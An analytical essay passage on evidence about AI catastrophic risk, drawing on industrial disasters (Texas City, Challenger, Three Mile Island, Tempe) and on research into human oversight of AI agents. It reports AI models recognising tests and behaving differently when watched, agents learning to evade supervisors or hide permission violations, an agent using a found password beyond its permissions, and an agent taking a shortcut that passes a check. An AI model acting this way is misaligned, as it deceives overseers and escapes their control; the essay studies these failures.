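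The four-step argument would at most make field studies useless, but this problem could make them harmful. Suppose researchers spend a year watching a bank's staff supervise AI agents and find that the staff catch nearly every serious error. The study is accurate, so a regulator makes the bank's method compulsory. Five years later, the agents have learned which errors the staff look for. Everyone is now worse off than if the regulator had known nothing, because it would at least have kept looking for a good method. OpenAI's failed repair in July was a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

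Critch and Krueger do not conclude that people should stop studying present systems. They want researchers to investigate which safety techniques will generalise, as a research problem in its own right. They also think fairness and accountability, which few people now count as safety problems, could matter for humanity's survival once AI has much more influence over the world, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today.

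There is already some evidence for a partial break. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some can change their behaviour to suit, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026). This strengthens the case for field studies of present systems, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers need to observe real use to learn how it behaves there. That advantage would disappear if a model also changed its behaviour in real use because its records might be read.

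The break might also be so large that nothing about the setting matters. If a system could defeat any supervisor under any rules, what field researchers had learned about supervisors would be irrelevant. But the claim that a system could do this is much stronger than the claim that future systems will sometimes deceive people. With less capable systems, how tired the supervisor is and whether she is allowed to stop the system will still affect the outcome.

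### What a clean record can show

People often point out that AI has been in use for years without a catastrophe. Researchers can use such a record to estimate an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe in a single run, meaning one task from start to finish. If each run has the same probability p of catastrophe, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, because at any higher rate at least one catastrophe would probably have occurred. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the bound after 100,000 runs without a catastrophe is about 3 in 100,000.

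That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of runs to come.

| Clean runs observed | Upper bound on the rate | Catastrophes a year still possible in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true rate may be zero. Even 100,000 clean runs, a very large number for a field study, can't rule out 30,000 catastrophes a year. Researchers would need about three billion clean runs to bring the limit below one a year.

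Even this is too generous, because the calculation assumes that runs don't affect one another, but OpenAI's agents did influence each other. Suppose the 100,000 runs came in 100 batches of 1,000 agents, and the agents in each batch influenced one another so strongly that the whole batch went well or badly together. Researchers would then have only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 3 per cent of batches.

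Rare settings cause a different problem. Suppose a catastrophe is certain in one setting, but that setting comes up only once in a million runs. There is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 runs would never include it, while a billion runs would include it about 1,000 times.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. If the developer replaces the model, the old record limits the new model's rate only to the extent that the two models are alike. The calculation therefore can't settle whether future systems will continue current patterns or break from them, because it already assumes continuity. If a system behaves well because someone is watching, even a billion observed runs put no limit on what it does when nobody is watching.

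A single bad event is enough to show that events of its kind can happen. An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can attack an outside company that nobody had asked them to attack, but it is weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI causes a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Harford thinks we may be able to learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, since we can observe the smaller ones. Safety researchers in other industries have argued about this idea for decades.

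Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in autumn 2026, they point out that insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of many similar drivers, but there are no comparable past events for extinction by AI. Scientists can still estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, because they can model the purely physical system involved. The criticism is aimed at alarming numbers, but it applies equally to reassuring ones, because the lack of comparable events leaves no more basis for calling the risk negligible than for putting it at 10 per cent.

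### The same problem in reverse

Laboratory researchers can test each new model as soon as it exists, but their results have to transfer too, from the test to the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam. They think this shows very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards the recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at.

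A laboratory test of safety can also measure the wrong thing. One persuasion test measured whether a model could get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity anyway, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Field data could show how large the gap is, but there is little of it. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. In a passage of their report quoted by Computer Weekly, they say the data are similarly limited for the great majority of risks. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They also say it is unclear whether present safeguards will be good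 enough for more capable systems, a worry that Critch and Krueger raised in 2020.

People from both sides of the dispute worked on the report. Kapoor was in its writing group, and Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and John McDermid were among its senior advisers. They may not agree with every line, but their involvement suggests that concern about the evaluation gap is not limited to one side.

Laboratory researchers can study the newest model but have to guess about the setting in which it will be used, while field researchers can study a real setting but have to guess about the next model. Predicting a catastrophe from a future system in ordinary use requires both guesses. Laboratory tests are faster, since they can be repeated in days or weeks, whereas a field study may take so long that the model is no longer in use when the results appear.

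Field researchers could use each model replacement to measure directly how well their findings transfer. When a hospital or a benefits office moves to a more capable model, its staff, rules and workload mostly stay the same. Researchers who had studied the place before could return and record which of their findings still held. After several upgrades they would know whether findings about institutions outlast findings about machines, as I have argued they should, or whether a more capable model changes the people around it faster than expected. Scenario exercises, in which real staff respond to an imagined system, could extend the evidence a little further into the future. Neither method would reveal much about a model that behaves well only when it predicts that someone is checking.

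## Do small failures give warning of disasters?

Harford hopes that smaller disasters can teach us about larger ones. That requires them to be roughly the same kind of failure at different sizes, which is true of some small failures and not others. People on both sides of the dispute over AI make this assumption when it suits them. Someone who studies biased software may say that a catastrophe would be the same kind of failure with more victims, and someone who studies frontier models may treat every odd act by an agent as a sign of worse to come. Insurers, engineers and sociologists have argued about the idea in older industries for nearly a century.

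### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents* still uses it to explain why staff should deal with near misses. Heinrich also thought that large and small accidents generally have the same causes, and he attributed 88 per cent of all accidents to unsafe acts by people. Together, these claims suggest that if workers behave more carefully, both minor injuries and deaths will fall.

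Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, who wrote a book on Heinrich's theories, objected that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation. Manuele also said that Heinrich's original files do not exist, so nobody can check the figures.

A more important objection is that, even if the ratio were right, it would not show that serious injuries fall when minor ones do. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates the triangle's descriptive claim, that serious injuries are rarer than minor ones, from its predictive claim, that if a company cuts its minor injuries by 20 per cent, its major injuries will also fall by 20 per cent. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out that European accident statistics do form a rough pyramid, but this supports only the descriptive claim. The invented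 figures below are for a factory with two unrelated dangers.

| | Minor injuries a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls and strains | 300 | 0.1 |
| Leaks of flammable gas | 10 | 0.9 |
| Whole factory | 310 | 1.0 |
| Whole factory after an 80% cut in falls and strains | 70 | 0.92 |

The factory starts with 310 minor injuries for every death. A campaign against falls and strains then cuts minor injuries by 77 per cent but deaths by only 8 per cent.

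General Motors seems to have been in a similar position in the late 1980s. In an interview with Safety+Health, its global safety director said he and his colleagues had noticed that the conditions that killed people had nothing to do with sprains and strains. The triangle was a "huge barrier" to convincing senior managers, who believed that preventing almost all minor injuries would somehow eliminate deaths.

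*Serious work accidents and their causes* defends Heinrich by saying he wanted to show how people could learn from the many minor accidents to prevent the serious ones. That is a better idea than the fixed ratio, but it doesn't specify which minor accidents to learn from. According to a Campbell Institute white paper, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, only some near misses contain the precursors of a death or serious injury.

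To find the small failures that warn of disasters, researchers have to compare the causes of both, which takes a lot of data. Bellamy (2018) describes a Dutch database that breaks accidents down by the barriers that should have prevented them. It covers more than 30,000 occupational accidents and 330 major-hazard accidents in which dangerous substances escaped. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on most AI harms, so nobody could build an equivalent for AI yet.

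### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, restarted a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). An instrument showed the level falling while the 170-foot tower was overfilling, and the high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid ran over the top, and the pressure opened the relief valves. The liquid then flowed into a disposal drum of 1950s design, shot out of the drum's open stack and evaporated. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum, and injured another 180 people.

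BP's managers had thought that safety at the refinery was improving. They judged it mainly by the rate of personal injuries, which was very low, and their formula gave a death the same weight as any other injury. Three people died there in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonuses. The refinery's business plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Senior executives had considered stepping in but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

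On the safety board's recommendation, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former American secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found serious problems at all five of the company's American refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" better injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. The panel said the government's workplace inspectors had made much the same mistake, since they concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare, catastrophic accidents.

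Small failures did give warning at the refinery. Between 1994 and 2004 there were eight serious releases from the same drum and stack. In six of them, flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level, where a spark could have ignited it. In the five years before the explosion, liquid rose above the range of the tower's instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the deviations on the last day were worse in degree but "similar in kind". BP had a computer system for reporting such events, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature or set an upper limit for the tower. The board's report is inconsistent about how many of the eight releases BP and the previous owner investigated, giving the number as none, two or three in different places.

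### Accidents without a usable warning

The warnings at Texas City were specific and repeated. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents would happen even to managers who heeded warnings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he classified technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity means the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means one step leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause or find a substitute.

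Perrow argued that a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and that serious accidents there are "normal". By this he meant that they follow from the way the system is built, not that they are frequent. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because if it fails the water escapes at once and the cause is clear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can interfere with one another for years without causing an accident.

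Normal accidents are hard to foresee from small failures. In a normal accident, several minor faults combine in a way that nobody imagined, and each may have happened before without doing any harm. An inspector with a complete list of the faults still wouldn't know which combination would cause an accident. Extra safety devices may increase the risk, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest.

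Other researchers replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these organisations' habits, such as acting on small irregularities, valuing maintenance as much as innovation, and checking one another's work. When something fails, the organisations investigate to improve the system rather than to find a culprit.

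The American navy's nuclear reactors make a good example. By 2007, its nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles since 1953, with a safety record that the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel called exemplary. (A former head of the naval programme sat on the panel.)

Researchers tend to choose high-reliability organisations to study because their records are good, but where disasters are rare, a good record can be partly luck. It is also hard for an organisation to acquire the habits of these organisations just by deciding to. In June 2004, nine months before its Texas City refinery exploded, BP surveyed its business units on how closely they resembled high-reliability organisations and found that across the company "mistakes may be held against people".

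The safety engineer Leveson, who sat on the Baker Panel, takes a position between the two. As Kroll and colleagues report, she thinks extra controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. At Texas City, all the deaths happened in or near the trailers, so putting the trailers somewhere else would probably have saved more lives than another alarm, without adding anything that could break.

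Large groups of fast AI agents look complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. But OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the July breach, so the breach was not a pure normal accident.

### Getting used to a warning

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied how people who see a warning many times can gradually stop treating it as one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but because the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers and their managers came to accept some as normal. Vaughan (1996) called this the normalisation of deviance. A few engineers did warn against launching in the cold, but according to Kroll and colleagues, their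 warnings did not prevail because of pressure at NASA and the contractor.

The damaged seals were a precursor to the disaster, which began with a failure of the same joint. Each flight with a damaged seal was evidence both that the seal could fail to work as designed and that a shuttle could survive this. People made the mistake of giving more weight to the survival.

The releases at Texas City could be misread in the same way, because they were weak evidence of safety. Suppose each release had a one-in-ten chance of causing a fatal explosion, a risk no refinery would knowingly accept. The chance of eight releases in a row without one would still be 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. By the previous section's reasoning about clean records, eight harmless releases can't rule out a chance as high as 31 per cent that the ninth would cause a fatal explosion.

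### From old disasters to AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that past disasters were freak accidents. They say the hazards were usually well known and organisations failed to act on them. They draw six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at any Speed* (1965), which argued that car makers shared responsibility for deaths they had blamed on drivers. AUC, short for area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another, such as harmful text from harmless. Kroll and colleagues mean that a system can do harm however well its model scores.

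| Lesson | Disasters used | How it appears in AI, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies talk of a race and ship unfinished products |
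| Bad news doesn't reach decision-makers | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity incidents | Companies rely on filters instead of governing the whole system |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Uber's self-driving car, Air France flight 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

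The paper also discusses the 2008 financial crisis and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. It mentions Bhopal and Fukushima in the abstract but draws no specific lessons from them.

Silicon Valley Bank is a clear case of a dismissed warning. The bank's risk staff ran a test that showed its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its depositors panicked and it collapsed.

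A system's good record can be misleading when the setting changes. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. It worked differently in the airliner in important ways, but nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

The comparison with AI is weak in three ways. All but one or two of the organisations in the table had a disaster, and the table includes none that rushed and suppressed bad news without having one. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology, but most technology companies have not had a disaster, so we can't use these preconditions to predict which company will. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites industry guidance that warning signs come before almost all serious accidents. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow that most warning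 signs lead to a serious accident.

The old hazards were also better understood. Everyone at Texas City knew that petrol vapour explodes, and the question was whether anyone would act on that knowledge. But researchers still disagree about what a highly capable AI agent might try to do. Kroll and colleagues think surprising behaviour is ordinary in complex software and isn't evidence of new capabilities, though they admit they don't know whether Leveson's method of accident analysis will work for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification.

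They reject questions about risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. This fits badly with their recommendation of the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why, since that is a way of studying a disaster that has not happened. Their lesson about safety reviewers without a veto also applies at least as well to a laboratory training a model to find software flaws as to a hospital buying a diagnostic tool.

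### A test for precursors

Texas City and Challenger suggest a test that depends on causes and not on counting. It begins with a particular disaster. An investigator writes down the steps that could lead to it and the barriers that should interrupt them, then looks for the minor failure on that path. If F is the minor failure and D the disaster, then

P(D) = P(F) × P(D | F) + P(not F) × P(D | not F)

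A small failure F is a precursor of a disaster D if it is one of the steps toward D, or removes one of the barriers against it, and so makes D more likely. The part of the risk that passes through F is P(F) × P(D | F). Texas City had eight releases in 11 years, or about 0.7 a year. If each had the invented one-in-ten chance of causing a fatal explosion, we would expect a disaster about every 14 years. A sprained ankle doesn't make an explosion more likely, so counting sprains gives us no information about the risk of one. People who use Heinrich's triangle to predict serious accidents assume that all minor accidents are equally likely to lead to one.

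Sometimes a minor failure shares only a distant cause with the disaster. Cuts to a plant's maintenance budget, for example, may lead to both a loose handrail and a broken level indicator. Mending the handrail won't prevent an explosion, but an inspector who notices it is loose might sensibly check the instruments, because it is a clue to the state of the organisation. Such clues can be unreliable. At Texas City, the injury rate improved while the equipment decayed.

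The lesson of a minor failure also depends on what stopped it from becoming a disaster. The event is partly reassuring if a barrier stopped it and the same barrier would work against something bigger, but not if it was just luck, as when a gas leak happens not to meet a spark.

### Three failures of AI systems

A company's hiring software might rank women below equally qualified men because its makers trained it on the company's past hiring decisions. This harm is real and may be illegal, but it is hard to find a step that it shares with, for example, a cyberattack by an AI agent outside human control. The software only ranks applicants, and correcting the ranking would leave the agent just as dangerous.

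A looser resemblance is that developers in both cases may have given a system a goal that only approximates what they wanted. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend far less on care for the same conditions, even though its developers had been worried about bias. An agent that cheats to raise its score is also following a poor measure. But fixing one system's measure doesn't fix the other's, so by this test the hiring tool is not a precursor of the cyberattack. The tool might be a clue if one company had built both systems and overruled the same reviewers each time. The better reason to fix it is that it harms applicants, which is reason enough even without a link to a catastrophe.

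A case in which a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm themselves is harder to classify, because the classification depends on why it happened. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but the model may have stopped refusing during a long conversation in which it went along with the user more and more. A patient user could exploit the same weakness to get help with a weapon, so the failure would count as a precursor because it shows that a barrier against a mass-casualty attack is unreliable. Alternatively, the model may have misread a remark that a friend would have understood, which would be little evidence of whether it would refuse to help with a weapon. To find out which happened, investigators would need the whole conversation and the developer's records of how it trained the model.

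An agent exceeding its permissions is the clearest example of a small failure that can warn of a disaster. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program, and it finds a password in a file and uses it to change a database that it had no permission to touch. The damage is small, but gaining unauthorized access is one of the steps by which an agent could escape its operators' control. The remaining barriers are that somebody notices and can switch the agent off. A company that ignored the event because no customer complained would be making the mistake BP made with releases from the drum at Texas City. We would learn very little from the same event about the risk of a different disaster, such as a user getting help with a pathogen.

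An agent is worse than a refinery in that it may learn to hide its failures. BP's workers didn't report every incident because they feared the consequences, but a working instrument would still have shown the true level in the tower. If a developer trains an agent by penalising detected permission violations, the agent may learn to stay within its permissions, or it may learn to avoid getting caught. The number of recorded violations would fall in both cases.

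## Why human oversight fails, and who is blamed

If an agent may have learned to hide its failures, somebody has to check what it does. The usual proposal is a human in the loop, a person who approves, corrects or stops an automated system. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight mandatory for high-risk systems. But Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 oversight policies and found that, on the evidence available, people cannot do what the policies require.

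When overseers fail, they often take the blame. Madeleine Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

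### Three Mile Island and Flight 447

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, accidentally stopped part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

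Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that most accounts left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running.

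In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot needs those readings, so it disconnected and left two junior pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and the plane was high enough to recover. But the Airbus controls didn't let either pilot sense what the other was doing, and one pushed while the other pulled. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the correct action set off the alarm. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

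French investigators named several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Few readers would have learned that Airbus already knew its sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

Elish thinks American regulations push blame towards pilots. They make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, and regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When an accident arises from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, the autopilot therefore counts as having worked correctly under its certification, and the failure is attributed to the pilot.

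### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver at the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and the car's systems and take over if something went wrong.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At 45 miles an hour, that was more than 110 metres away. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that the purpose was to "reduce the potential for erratic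 behavior". Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact.

Coverage focused on Uber at first but turned to the driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and never faced a criminal trial.

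Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains.

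The NTSB was harder on the company than the prosecutors were. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first, according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. But the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable. Uber's vehicle had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and he thinks anyone supervising it would inevitably have lost vigilance.

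### Two claims about the overseer

People often use cases like Tempe to argue both that the overseer takes blame that belongs to others and that the overseer could not have prevented the accident, but either claim can be true without the other.

| Accident | Could the operator have prevented it? | Who took most of the blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Perhaps, but the control room misled them | Operators |
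| Therac-25 radiation machine, 1980s | No, because the display showed that no dose had been given | Manufacturer |
| Air France 447, 2009 | In principle, by lowering the nose | Pilots |
| Tempe, 2018 | Probably, by watching the road | Safety driver |

The technicians who operated the Therac-25 had almost no way to know that it was giving patients massive overdoses, and they escaped blame. Elish suggests one reason is that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard, so Vasquez bears some responsibility, even if Uber deserved more blame than it got.

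Only the claim about prevention is directly relevant to catastrophic risk. If a laboratory's overseers can't stop a dangerous agent, the public faces the same danger whether a court later punishes the person on duty or the chief executive.

"Could have prevented it" is ambiguous. Vasquez could have watched the road, as any individual driver could. But suppose a company puts 100 drivers in cars that hardly ever need them, and each driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time. On average, five cars are then unsupervised at any moment, and the company can predict that number even though nobody can predict which five. A court judging one driver's conduct can reasonably ask what she could have done, but for preventing disasters it is more useful to know how often people in her position succeed.

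Unfair blame matters to catastrophic risk indirectly, because it delays learning. When the operator is blamed, the obvious remedy is to replace the operator rather than change the system. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's automatic braking available while its own software was driving, which helps protect pedestrians when a future driver is inattentive. Convicting Vasquez added no such protection. The prosecutor who cleared Uber gave no reasons, so other companies testing self-driving cars learned little about what the law required of them.

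Blame also discourages people from reporting mistakes, as it did at BP. The NTSB tries to avoid this by separating investigation from punishment. It does not assign fault for the accidents it investigates, and federal law bars people from using its reports in damages lawsuits over those accidents. It named Vasquez's distraction as the cause, but it addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety agency and an association of vehicle administrators, all of which could change how companies run such tests.

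### How attention fails

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is a position paper that connects decades of research on automation to AI agents. It reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Four mechanisms explain most of the failures it describes.

The best-known cause of failed oversight is lost vigilance. People find it hard to watch for failures that almost never happen, and more reliable machines fail less often. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own.

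People also lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them for those cases. The two junior pilots of Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, and Elish reports that this may be why they mishandled a stall that is simple to correct.

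The last mechanism is a lack of time or authority. Users of AI agents often have to approve action after action while doing their own work, and eventually stop reading what they approve. A reviewer whose manager rewards output has a reason to approve quickly. In Elish's account, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising a capable system weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. The claim is well supported for aircraft and factories. For AI agents, much of the evidence consists of users' self-reports and studies of other activities, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such evidence doesn't measure how often a supervisor misses a dangerous action.

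They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not yet observed in a deployed system but which would be worse. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce smooth summaries, and overseers will find those agents even harder to question.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of the plan as the agent carries it out. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people.

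### Ten thousand actions a day

Even an overseer with perfect concentration would run out of time. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and each took 30 seconds to review, the reviews would take 83 hours a day, enough work for 11 people on eight-hour shifts. A single reviewer working one shift would have less than three seconds per action.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a single reviewer who saw every action would see one harmful action a day. If 11 reviewers split the work, each would see one every 11 working days, with about 10,000 harmless actions in between.

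Reviewers also miss some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones. If they catch 90 per cent of harmful actions, they will miss about 36 a year. If they also wrongly stop 1 per cent of harmless actions, they will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The people who receive these alarms will soon expect them to be false.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a study in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read them, or 19 seconds a message, before checking whether they were right.

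### Delegated discretion

Passi and Singh's primer, published by Data & Society, explains why reading the final answer isn't enough to oversee an agent. We delegate only an action to an airbag, but we also let an agent choose its method, as OpenAI did in July. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step while still producing a plausible result.

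In one field study, the staff of a computational biology laboratory tested coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the accepted margin, so it passed the test. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

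Another of the laboratory's examples shows what a good check looks like. The agent has to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. The lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. He can see in a moment whether they do, without reading the agent's log. But the plot can miss small errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

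Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they studied, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and gave users much less help in knowing when to use them. Giving the agent detailed instructions beforehand helps only up to a point. The laboratory's staff found that the agent made mistaken assumptions when they specified too little, but that specifying too much meant doing most of the work themselves.

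The evidence is a set of cases from one laboratory, chosen because they are instructive. We can't tell from these cases how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes, and the scientists mostly examined the agents' work afterwards, with time and expertise that few supervisors have. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two publications are not independent. Tech Policy Press uses the phrase "oversight fallacy" for a different problem in government, where a system often does harm while working as its designers intended, so an official who checks its outputs for errors won't find any.

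### Choosing from one option

Designers can make an overseer's task easier by removing bad options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this in a preregistered experiment with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. When an alarm announced a problem such as bad weather, the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group.

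People with a single option chose correctly more often and more quickly than everyone else. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and the people with one option felt less responsible for it than the others did. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt.

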